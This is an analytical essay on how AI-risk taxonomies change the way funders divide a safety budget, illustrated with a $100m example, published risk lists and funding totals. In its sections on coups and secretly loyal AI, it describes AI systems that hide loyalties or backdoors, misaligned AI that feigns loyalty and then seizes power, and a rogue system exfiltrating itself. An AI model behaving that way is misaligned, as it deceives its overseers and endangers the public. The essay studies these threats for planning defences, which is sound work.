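# How the choice of AI risk categories changes the way a budget is divided

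## What it means for a budget to depend on its categories

Organisations that spend money on reducing AI risks usually sort those risks into categories and then decide how much each category should get. Philanthropic funders, AI laboratories and governments all do this, but with different lists. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, treats the capture of power by elites as a "top-down" form of misuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats it as a separate problem. A funder could agree with both about how likely and how bad such an outcome would be, and still have to choose whether to budget for it under misuse or separately.

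A budget depends on its categories when changing them changes how much money goes to work against a particular danger, even though nobody's beliefs about the danger have changed. This is a defect in the method, because moving AI-assisted coups to another heading does not make a coup less likely or a grant that would help prevent one less useful. Sometimes a funder redraws its list because it has learned something, for instance that the same remedy works against two risks. In that case money probably should move, because the funder's beliefs have changed.

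### Four kinds of risk

Most disputes about boundaries involve misuse, misalignment, power concentration and gradual disempowerment. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has the knowledge to tell that they are wrong.

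Power concentration is about who ends up in charge. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call it extreme only if AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without such an actor or a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and cooperation. As AI replaces people in those roles, that reason weakens. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to represent its citizens. People could gradually lose influence until they can no longer regain it.

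These definitions overlap, and Shah and colleagues say their own risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Someone planning safety measures can apply the remedies for both, but someone drawing up a budget that counts each dollar once has to choose which line to put it on.

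### Pathways, categories and carvings

A *pathway* is one specific way AI could cause a catastrophe. A *category* is a group of pathways that gets one line in a budget, and a *carving* is one way of sorting all the pathways into categories, with each pathway in exactly one category. A funder can change a carving in three ways: *split* a category, *merge* two, or *reassign* a pathway from one to another. The pathways themselves stay the same, so they provide a fixed basis for checking whether the change has moved any money.

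Treating the pathways as fixed is a choice. Someone could divide "misuse by criminals and terrorists" into cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the same questions would then arise about those smaller pathways. But two budgets with different headings can be compared only if some units stay the same in both.

A *weight* is the importance a funder gives to a pathway or category, such as its share of total expected harm (roughly, likelihood multiplied by severity). An *allocation rule* is a procedure for turning a list of categories, and judgements about them, into budget shares.

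### The same $100m under two carvings

Take a funder with $100m and five pathways:

- *Rogue AI* is a misaligned system, or many of them, that escapes human control. This is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it.
- *Secretly loyal AI* appears to behave as intended but has a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies.
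- *Open seizure of power with AI* involves no hidden disposition. A head of state might, for example, have military AI systems that obey the office-holder instead of the law, and use them to stage a coup.
- *Misuse by criminals and terrorists* covers attacks by people who want to do damage or make money, without any plan to rule.
- *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

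The funder gives these pathways weights of 35, 10, 15, 20 and 20, which add up to 100. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a survey or model.

Carving A has three categories. Misalignment contains rogue AI, secretly loyal AI and gradual disempowerment; misuse contains the criminals and terrorists; and concentration contains only open seizure. Carving B has four categories. Misuse is unchanged, concentration contains both secretly loyal AI and open seizure, gradual disempowerment has its own category, and misalignment contains only rogue AI. Both carvings are defensible. People who sort risks by whether a system's aims have gone wrong will lean towards A, while those who sort by who ends up holding power will lean towards B.

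Now suppose the funder follows a simple rule and splits the budget equally among the categories, then splits each category's share equally among its pathways.

| Pathway | Weight | Category in A | Money under A | Category in B | Money under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 35 | Misalignment | $11.1m | Misalignment | $25.0m |
| Secretly loyal AI | 10 | Misalignment | $11.1m | Concentration | $12.5m |
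| Open seizure of power | 15 | Concentration | $33.3m | Concentration | $12.5m |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | 20 | Misuse | $33.3m | Misuse | $25.0m |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20 | Misalignment | $11.1m | Gradual disempowerment | $25.0m |

Rogue AI gets more than twice as much under B as under A. Open seizure loses almost two-thirds of its money. The weights are the same in both cases, and it is easy to see why they make no difference. If a carving has $k$ categories, and a pathway shares its category with others so that the category holds $n$ pathways in all, then the pathway receives

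$$\frac{\$100\text{m}}{k \times n}.$$

Rogue AI gets $100m ÷ (3 × 3), or about $11.1m, under carving A, and $100m ÷ (4 × 1), or $25m, under carving B. The calculation doesn't use the weight of 35, so B's division is closer to the weights than A's only by luck.

The misuse row loses $8.3m, even though the category has the same name and the same single pathway in both carvings. Going from A to B in two steps shows why. The first step reassigns secretly loyal AI from misalignment to concentration. There are still three categories at $33.3m each, so misuse keeps its $33.3m, while the other four pathways now get $16.7m apiece. The second step splits gradual disempowerment from misalignment to make a fourth category. The same $100m is now divided four ways, so every category gets $25m, including misuse, which was not part of the split. Under equal shares, a reassignment therefore moves money only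 among the pathways in the two categories it touches, whereas a split can take money from pathways in any category.

### A category's share and a pathway's money

A change in a category's share is not always a sign of trouble. Suppose a different funder has already settled what each pathway gets, and the amounts match the weights: $35m for rogue AI, $10m for secretly loyal AI and so on. An accountant then prepares two summaries. Under carving A, the misalignment line is $65m. Under carving B, it is $35m, concentration has risen from $15m to $25m, and a new line for gradual disempowerment shows $20m. The misalignment line has shrunk by nearly half because some pathways have moved to other headings, but every project's funding is the same. This is harmless unless somebody reads the two summaries as evidence of a change in policy.

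A budget depends on its categories if changing them changes how much money reaches any pathway. A rule is *carving-invariant* if the amount each pathway gets stays the same however the risks are carved into categories. The funder with the settled amounts uses such a rule, but the funder with equal shares does not.

A category's total and the funding for a pathway within it can even move in opposite directions. In the equal-shares example, the misalignment category falls from $33.3m under A to $25m under B, while rogue AI, which is what most people understand by "misalignment", rises from $11.1m to $25m. A board member looking only at the category totals would think the funder had become less worried about misaligned AI, and might ask for a correction in the wrong direction.

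The example assumes that each dollar serves a single pathway, but much real work serves more than one. 80,000 Hours lists alignment audits, which look for hidden aims in an AI system, among the promising ways to prevent power concentration, and the same audit could also find a rogue system that serves nobody. Tracing money to pathways then requires judgement about how to divide the credit. The distinction still holds, because the audit does the same work whichever heading it is budgeted under.

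### Where categories enter a decision

Categories can affect a budget through people's judgements, the allocation rule, or the organisation that spends the money. These routes are worth distinguishing because fixing a problem in one does not fix the others.

Somebody has to judge the weights before any rule can use them. People's judgements and allocations tend to shift with the way options are grouped, which psychologists call *partition dependence*. *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein) illustrates this with two retirement plans. One employer's menu lists domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds, while another's lists stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds. An employee who spreads savings evenly across the menu will have two-thirds in stocks at the first firm and one-third at the second, although both offer the same investments.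 *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) demonstrates the effect in experiments, including some in which people divided money among beneficiaries. The effect was weaker in people with more experience of telling the options apart, so expert grant-makers may be less prone to it than most subjects.

Beliefs can be biased in the same way. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, found this kind of bias when people distributed money, choices or belief over a fixed set of possibilities. Weights are largely statements of belief, so the bias can affect them too. If a funder's advisers drift towards a third each when weighing the three categories of carving A, they may drift towards a quarter each when weighing the four categories of carving B. Even a carving-invariant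 rule would then pass the difference on to the pathways.

The rule can do damage even when the weights are flawless, as equal shares does by ignoring them. Few funders would adopt equal shares as official policy. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, put significant resources behind several worldviews (bundles of debatable beliefs that each favour one kind of giving). He added that this did not mean dividing the money evenly. Equal shares is still a useful rule to start from, because its arithmetic is easy to follow and people tend towards it without formally adopting it. Some rules that do use the weights also fail the test.

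Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, used archival data to show that firms with several businesses allocate capital with a bias towards equality across their business units, however many they have. An older explanation for this bias was conflict between headquarters and the divisions. To rule that out, the researchers asked experienced managers to allocate capital in a hypothetical firm, where no such conflict could arise. The allocations still varied with the divisions and subdivisions the managers were shown, which suggests that the bias comes partly from managers' own tendency to even out capital across the categories in the organisation chart.

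But an organisation can also fix the division of money even if no one is biased. Karnofsky describes a funder that chooses its focus areas, hires people to lead each one, and aims to give them a great deal of autonomy. This is a reasonable way to work because specialists find better grants, but once each team has its own budget, a project competes mainly with others assigned to the same team. Under carving A, a proposal on gradual disempowerment would go to a misalignment team, whose staff may well have come from technical work on rogue AI. Under carving B, it would go to people hired to work on that subject. Its chances of being funded could differ a good deal between the two, even if all the staff agreed on the weights.

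The boundaries of funds can also change. In 2026 EA Funds, which makes grants with donors' money, announced the closure of its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, and opened a Transformative AI Fund whose scope overlaps substantially but not exactly with the old one. For now, the new fund will support work on biosecurity and nuclear risk only where it involves AI. Its managers say they see fewer opportunities in those areas and have limited expertise in them, so the new boundary partly reflects beliefs about where money does good and is not just a relabelling. Whatever the reason, an applicant whose pandemic project has nothing to do with AI has to get the money from another fund.

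## Drawing up the list and counting what is already spent

A funder that needs a list of AI risks has plenty to choose from. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Most of the best-known lists were written for purposes other than dividing money, such as planning research or writing rules for AI companies, and they sort the risks to suit those purposes. A funder that uses one of these lists will therefore usually be dividing its budget by categories designed for something else.

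### What the published lists sort by

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the remedy each calls for. A developer addresses misuse by trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. It addresses misalignment by trying to train the system well and, in case that fails, by also restricting and monitoring the system as it would an untrusted employee. Mistakes are harms that the system did not know it would cause, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that it does not know needs maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce these. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm.

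The principle works less well for structural risks. Shah and colleagues write that each of these often needs its own approach, and that they are much harder for AI developers to address because the solution may be new norms or institutions. The main thing these risks have in common, then, is that a developer's usual tools do not work on them. A developer can reasonably keep them in one category, but a government or foundation can pay for new institutions, so it might want several budget lines where DeepMind has one category.

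*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the Center for AI Safety, sorts risks by type of cause. Malicious use covers harm that somebody intends, the AI race covers competitive pressure, organisational risks cover accidents at the organisations that build and deploy AI, and rogue AIs cover problems that start inside the systems themselves, such as goals that drift. Competition and careless organisations make catastrophes more likely rather than being catastrophes themselves, so one chain of events can pass through several categories. In one of the paper's fictional stories, a startup's bioengineering model leaks onto the internet and an extremist group uses it to design a virus. The paper puts this story under malicious use but accidental leaks under organisational risks. A funder with a separate budget line for each category would have to decide which one should pay for preventing the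 leak.

CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, divides risks into three categories by who is responsible: people for misuse, AI systems for misalignment, and nobody in particular for systemic risk, where many actors each contribute a little. The list resembles DeepMind's without the "mistakes" category, except that CeSIA counts harms from several AI systems interacting as misalignment, whereas Shah and colleagues count them as structural if no single system is at fault. Slattery and colleagues list multi-agent risks separately.

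The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts AI risks into three categories, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, malfunctions include both unreliable systems and a possible loss of control, while systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy. A chatbot that gives wrong answers and a system that escapes human control therefore fall into the same category.

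The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "systemic" differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the code's four systemic risks as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The international report classes loss of control as a malfunction instead. Anyone who compared "systemic risk" budgets based on the two documents would therefore be comparing work on escaped AI systems with work on labour markets. Slattery and colleagues call this kind of confusion the jingle-jangle fallacy, a term from psychology for using one name for different things or different names for the same thing.

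Slattery and colleagues wanted a single common scheme but ended up with two, because they could not merge the two kinds of framework they reviewed. Some frameworks dealt with how, when or why a risk arises, and others listed particular hazards and harms. Causal categories such as "deliberate human action" were too broad to pick out a particular harm, and many harms did not fit neatly into one causal category. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and AI system safety, divided into 24 subdomains. They placed 1,480 of the 1,725 risks in the causal taxonomy and 1,506 in the domain taxonomy. The rest lacked the necessary detail or did not meet their definition of a risk.

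The repository's percentages are shares of entries in other people's lists, not weights. AI systems are the cause in 42% of the coded risks and human decisions in 38%, and 62% of the risks arise after deployment, compared with 13% before it. If the next framework divides cyberattacks into five types, it adds five entries, even though cyberattacks are no more dangerous than before. Slattery and colleagues note that the repository does not capture how likely or severe any of the risks are.

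### Equal shares under each list

Dividing a budget equally among the categories in each list gives a rough idea of how much the choice of list could matter. The table shows how much of a $100m budget would go to the category closest to misalignment. None of the lists' authors proposes dividing money this way.

| List | Lines | Line closest to misalignment | Equal share of $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
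| Shah and colleagues, only the two areas they work on | 2 | Misalignment | $50.0m |
| CeSIA | 3 | Misalignment | $33.3m |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3 | Malfunctions | $33.3m |
| Shah and colleagues, all four areas | 4 | Misalignment | $25.0m |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | 4 | Rogue AIs | $25.0m |
| EU code of practice | 4 | Loss of control | $25.0m |
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | 7 | AI system safety, failures and limitations | $14.3m |
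| Slattery and colleagues, subdomains | 24 | AI pursuing its own goals | $4.2m |

The top figure is twelve times the bottom one, which could be lower still. "AI pursuing its own goals" is one of six subdomains within AI system safety, so it would get only $2.4m if a funder divided the money equally among the seven domains and then equally within each. Under the international report's categories, the same two-step division would give loss of control $16.7m, half of the malfunctions money, if reliability received the other half.

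Some of this spread comes from differences in scope. The 24 subdomains include environmental harm and exposure to toxic content, which a funder concerned only with catastrophes would remove. This narrows the budget's purpose, so the remaining budget lines should get more. The test of whether a rule divides the money the same way however the risks are categorized applies only when the categories cover the same pathways.

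Identical figures can also be misleading. Misalignment under DeepMind's four areas and loss of control under the EU code each get $25m, but the money could go to quite different work. Shah and colleagues give, as one example of misalignment, a loan assessment system that disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups. That kind of unequal treatment belongs under discrimination in the repository and would have no obvious place under loss of control in the EU code.

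### Which list suits which purpose

Sorting risks by remedy makes sense for a research team, since people who can build a monitoring system for one risk can often build one for a similar risk. Overlaps between categories do little harm here because the team can combine remedies.

Legal categories have less room to overlap, because companies need to know their duties in advance and courts need to know who is to blame. CeSIA's sorting by responsibility helps courts assign blame. The EU's list is more useful for setting duties, because developers can test a model for most of what is on it. Chin observes that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies already include capability tests, and that the industry's Frontier Model Forum lists CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as its areas of consensus. Slow changes in society are harder to test for in a single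 model, which may be one reason the code's four risks do not include them.

Lists written to explain the subject can be short and a little untidy. The Center for AI Safety wrote its overview for a wide audience and illustrated each category with a story. Readers can follow the story about the leaked model whichever heading it comes under. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gathers evidence for policymakers without recommending policies, so it can also use broad headings.

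Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies go through all 24 subdomains when they review the design of a product. A checklist for that purpose should be long, because an extra line takes the reviewer a few minutes and might catch something. Slattery and colleagues also recommend using their taxonomies to inform decisions about allocating resources, but an extra line in a budget can take money away from all the others, as the split in the $100m example did. It would be safer to use the 24 subdomains to check that nothing is missing, and then to draw up the budget lines separately.

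Sorting by remedy is probably the best starting point for budgeting, because a funder can pay for an audit or a training course but not directly for "less misalignment". The funder would still need to record how much each pathway benefits, because alignment audits, monitoring and access controls can each serve more than one. Shah and colleagues, for example, recommend monitoring and access controls against both misuse and misalignment.

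### Checking a list for gaps and overlaps

The simplest way to check a list for gaps is to compare it with a longer one. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covers 8 of their 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of the frameworks. A funder may have good reasons to leave out most of the 24 subdomains, but it should be able to state them.

Chin offers a different check, based on seven features that a risk can have:

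- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want
- whether humans, AI systems or both cause it
- whether one agent is involved or many
- whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback loops and cascading failures
- whether the harm reaches people outside the activity that caused it
- whether it is an immediate effect or a consequence of some earlier effect

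A funder can use this as a check by taking each possible answer in turn and looking for a pathway that matches it. None of the five pathways in the $100m example covers a catastrophe caused by an AI system simply failing at its task. Shah and colleagues suggest that an AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, or that armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy a system that makes a disastrous error. They consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, so a funder who agreed might give such a pathway a small weight. But leaving it off the list by accident gives it a weight of zero without anyone having judged the risk. The five pathways also omit indirect consequences, such as the political breakdown that Chin imagines following mass unemployment.

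An "other" category makes any list formally complete. Slattery and colleagues needed one in their causal taxonomy because about a fifth of the coded risks had no clear human or AI cause. But if the budget were split equally among categories, "other" would get as much money as misalignment, even if nobody could name anything in it worth funding.

To find overlaps, two people can separately sort the same pathways and a sample of past grants, then compare their answers. Where they disagree, the boundary needs a written rule. They would very likely disagree about secretly loyal AI and gradual disempowerment. Slattery and colleagues had to make similar choices, and put each overlapping risk into the single domain that seemed most relevant. AI-generated disinformation, for example, had to go under either misinformation or malicious actors. One person coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested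 whether outsiders would make the same choices. Chin describes how the literature covers and categorises catastrophic AI risks as "fairly subjective".

A debatable choice of category matters more in a budget, where it can decide which team considers a proposal, than in a research database, where the reader can still find the entry. A funder would do well to settle its tie-breaking rule before it knows how much money is at stake, and to record the second-best category for each doubtful case so that it can recalculate the totals later.

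### Counting what funders already spend

A funder that has finished its list of risk categories will usually want to know how much money already goes to each one. That figure also depends on the list, and on how the person counting classifies organisations that fit more than one category.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which was giving away money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended 89 organisations for funding. An analyst went through their websites, assigned each organisation to one or two cause areas, and calculated a minimum and maximum funding total for each area. The minimum included only organisations that clearly worked mainly or entirely in that area. The maximum also included the full amount for every organisation that had the area as one of its two.

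| Area | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2m | $30.6m | $29.4m |
| Biosecurity | $2.3m | $2.9m | $2.6m |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03m | $0.29m | $0.16m |
| Various | $1.3m | $2.9m | $2.1m |

The minimums add up to $31.8m and the maximums to $36.7m, while the true total was $34.2m. Each sum is off by about $2.5m, the amount that went to organisations with two areas. AI's minimum and maximum also differ by about $2.5m, so every one of those organisations must have had AI as one of its areas. The uncertainty hardly matters for AI, whose share is between 82% and 89%, but it makes the figures for a small category very imprecise. The maximum for other global catastrophic risks is almost ten times the minimum.

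The analyst used the midpoints as best guesses, which splits each mixed organisation's money equally between its two areas. This is the equal-shares rule again, applied to one organisation at a time. The analyst considered only the last two years of each organisation's work, partly because many past grantees had recently moved into AI. Looking further back would probably have put more of them in two areas.

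Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder, and there are at least three totals for its AI spending in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts 189 grants worth $324.3m in the public database of Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, then adds $85.0m from a second Coefficient fund, for opportunities in global catastrophic risk, and uses the total of $409.3m in its summary. In Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says it committed $351m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168m in 2024.

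The largest of the three totals is 26% above the smallest. Part of the difference comes from what each count includes as AI safety, but that cannot explain all of it. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a notice for grant applicants, lists governance and policy among the areas the fund supports. Coefficient's description of the $351m mentions neither, yet that figure is larger than the fund's total. Some commitments may be missing from the database or recorded under a different year, and some of the fieldbuilding money may have come from the second fund.

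The database also changes after the year has ended. In the two weeks before October 1, 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0m to $85.0m, and Manifund infers that Coefficient re-dates or reclassifies some grants. New grants can also take a while to appear. At the start of November 2026, the two funds' combined total for the year so far was $286.9m, although Coefficient had committed $352m to its AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work in August alone. The missing grants included $160m to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

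Commitments also differ from annual spending. Coefficient's $68m grant to the research group Epoch AI covers three years, so it could count as $68m in one year or roughly $23m in each of three. Adding up several funders' totals can also count the same dollar twice. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6m over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and now makes its own grants. Manifund warns that such money may appear in both organisations' rows.

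### The missing breakdown by type of risk

There seems to be no reliable public breakdown of AI safety funding in 2025 or 2026 by misalignment, misuse and power concentration, which would be the most useful figure for someone dividing money among those three. One reason is that funders seldom organise their work that way. Coefficient's main headings describe activities, such as technical research and capacity building. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience covers biological threats, cyber threats, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. The Swiss funder Macroscopic's focuses include misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. SFF divided its 2026 grants into its own tracks. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin comes closest, since its subjects include loss of control, cybersecurity, CBRN and power concentration, but it opened only in September 2026 and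 has no full year of spending to count.

Many grantees would be hard to classify even if every funder used the same headings. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments made to the research organisation during 2025 by Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and others. The money supports both technical research and field-building. A conference that brings researchers into the field might lead to work on rogue AI, misuse or both, and nobody can know the proportions when the grant is made. SFF's mixed organisations received about 7% of its money. That share would probably be much higher if grants were counted by type of risk, because nearly all general field-building would count as mixed.

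Suppose that out of $100m in existing grants, $35m clearly goes to misalignment, $15m to misuse and $5m to power concentration, and the remaining $45m supports all three. Under the SFF count's method, misalignment would get between $35m and $80m, misuse between $15m and $60m, and power concentration between $5m and $50m. These ranges overlap too much to show which area gets the least.

An analyst who wanted single figures might divide the mixed $45m equally, adding $15m to each area. The totals would then be $50m for misalignment, $30m for misuse and $20m for concentration, so concentration would look the most underfunded. If the analyst split concentration into seizures of power by governments and seizures by companies, the mixed money would be divided four ways, at $11.25m each. Misuse would fall to $26.25m, and the two kinds of concentration together would rise to $27.5m. Misuse would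 then be the least-funded of the three areas, although no grant had changed.

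## Placing the doubtful cases: AI loyal to a small group, and gradual disempowerment

Two of the five pathways in the $100m example, secretly loyal AI and gradual disempowerment, could each go in more than one category. A funder can place a pathway by asking who ends up with power, what causes the failure, or which work would prevent it. Rogue AI belongs under misalignment by all three tests, because an AI system ends up with power, the cause is that its aims went wrong, and alignment research would help to prevent that. For the two doubtful pathways the tests give different answers, and the funder has to decide which test counts most.

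### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three risk factors.

One doubtful case is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaces these people with obedient AI systems no longer needs their support. In one of the paper's scenarios, which involves no concealment, an army under pressure from a rival power hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup.

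Another is secret loyalty, where Forethought worries most about the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive who had replaced the staff with obedient AI systems could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on, until armed forces were using secretly loyal systems that had passed their security tests.

The last factor is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials might control AI that far surpasses everyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking. They could develop new weapons without human staff who might alert the public. They might not need to overpower a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access also makes the other two factors worse. For instance, a chief executive could use it to hide a secret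 loyalty from everyone else.

In the $100m example, open loyalty and exclusive access both belong under open seizure of power, and the tests mostly give this placement. People end up with power, they get it by using AI that does what they ask, and most of the remedies limit what leaders can do. Forethought recommends rules against AI systems helping with coups, sharing capabilities among several independent parties, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise includes cases where the technology behaves as its operators intend. It also warns that concentrated influence alone is not a catastrophe, because a case for catastrophe must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. A funder setting a weight for open seizure should therefore count only the cases that meet that standard.

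Even a case that starts as open seizure can be hard to place, because it could end as rogue AI. A coup leader might unknowingly rely on a misaligned system that is pretending to be loyal. Forethought thinks such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

### Where to put secretly loyal AI

Secretly loyal AI could be classed as misalignment, concentration of power or misuse. The argument for classing it as misalignment is that the system hides its real aim from its overseers, as a rogue system might, and that alignment audits look for hidden aims. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a loyalty planted by a spy is misalignment because the developer did not intend the harm. The definition is harder to apply if the developer's own chief executive planted the loyalty.

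AI loyal to a small group could belong under concentration because the danger comes largely from the person the system serves. Kwon and colleagues, in the 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that person or organisation the *principal*. They distinguish secret loyalties from misalignment that emerges in training, and so from rogue AI, because a secret loyalty has a principal, which gives defenders something specific to look for. They also distinguish secret loyalties from open ones, which separates them from the open seizures that carving B puts in the same category. Public scrutiny, market pressure and governance might deal with a loyalty that a company has written down, but a secret one is designed to escape all of these, so Kwon and colleagues think it needs technical solutions.

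AI loyal to a small group could count as misuse, because somebody usually plants the loyalty on purpose. *AI Integrity* (2026) groups secret loyalties with other ways of subverting a model, such as backdoors, where a trigger phrase sets off malicious behaviour. This grouping makes them a security problem. However, the misuse category in the $100m example covers criminals and terrorists, and the usual remedy of keeping dangerous capabilities away from outsiders does little about a chief executive who already has them.

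The test of what causes the failure is harder to apply than it looks, because a loyalty could also arise by accident. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong separates where a system's hidden motive came from and what the motive is:

| | Loyalty to a principal | Another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | An employee tampers with training data to make the system loyal to them | An extremist tampers with training data to insert an ideology |
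| Accidental | A badly designed reward makes the system loyal to the chief executive | The system develops a drive for self-preservation during training |

Suppose one funder sorts by origin, putting the top row under misuse and the bottom row under misalignment. Another sorts by content, putting the left column under concentration and the right column under misalignment. They agree only on the bottom-right cell, the accidental drive for self-preservation. The post's author thinks most of the probability lies in that cell and the top-left one, so the funders' biggest disagreement is over whether an intentional loyalty counts as misuse or concentration.

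The bottom-left cell already has a close example. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the position paper by its authors, counts a loyalty as secret only if someone caused it intentionally, so an accident like this would not qualify. The pathway in the $100m example does include accidental loyalties. They probably add little to its weight, because an accidental loyalty does not come with a principal who is trying to seize power, and a chief executive who discovered one might simply report it.

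The remaining test asks which work would prevent the harm. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment:

- Defenders might be able to reproduce the method used to plant a loyalty and learn to recognise its traces, although the author calls this a weak claim.
- An attacker would probably have to give instructions to an AI system that does research, and defenders can monitor what people ask such systems to do.
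- A single principal is unlikely to have compromised every company, so models from different companies can check each other's work. A failure of alignment methods might affect all of them at once.
- Catching the culprit makes it much harder for that person to try again, whereas a misaligned system has no culprit.
- Auditors can test for loyalty to particular people. The author estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes every insider with access to training.

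Much of this is security work that would do little against rogue AI. Audits would help with both, but they can miss secret loyalties, so a funder should not rely on them alone.

Some alignment research might even make secret loyalties more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a general dilemma in which a sufficiently powerful AI system might disempower humanity if it is misaligned, but would give whoever controls it an unparalleled concentration of power if it is aligned. An attacker who plants a loyalty also has to solve a version of the alignment problem, because the system must end up with the intended aim. Better methods for giving AI systems particular aims could therefore help the attacker, while better audits would help the defenders, and a misalignment budget can pay for both.

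Concentration is probably the best place for secretly loyal AI in a budget. A misalignment team would have reason to fund audits anyway, but less reason to fund controls on executives or rules that make governments buy from several suppliers. But a concentration team made up of policy specialists might judge technical proposals badly, so it would need at least one reviewer who knows alignment research.

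### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could begin with AI working well. A financial firm adopts AI traders that outperform human ones, or a politician wins an election with the help of AI advisers. Their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy. Public services come to run on AI systems that government officials no longer understand well enough to change.

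In gradual disempowerment, AI systems follow instructions and deceive no one, but they pursue measures of success that only roughly match what is good for people. For example, a media company's AI might make its content more and more addictive, changing what people want. As people lose influence, they become less able to correct such problems. These problems can also spread, because an economy that no longer serves most people can influence the government that might have fixed it.

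Chin describes a similar pathway, in which AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford basic needs. It has no single responsible agent or defining event. The original hazard is that AI systems are good at many tasks, which is largely what people want from them, so there is little to prevent at that stage. Most efforts to reduce the risk therefore have to come later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

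### The dispute over whether it is a separate risk

Davidson, who co-wrote the coups paper, does not think gradual disempowerment is an important risk in its own right. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson argues that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power.

The economic part of the argument is that some people would still own capital if AI took all the jobs. People would stop earning wages, but AI systems could invest that capital for its owners, who would receive the income, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. Davidson agrees that this could concentrate wealth enormously, but it would not disempower everyone.

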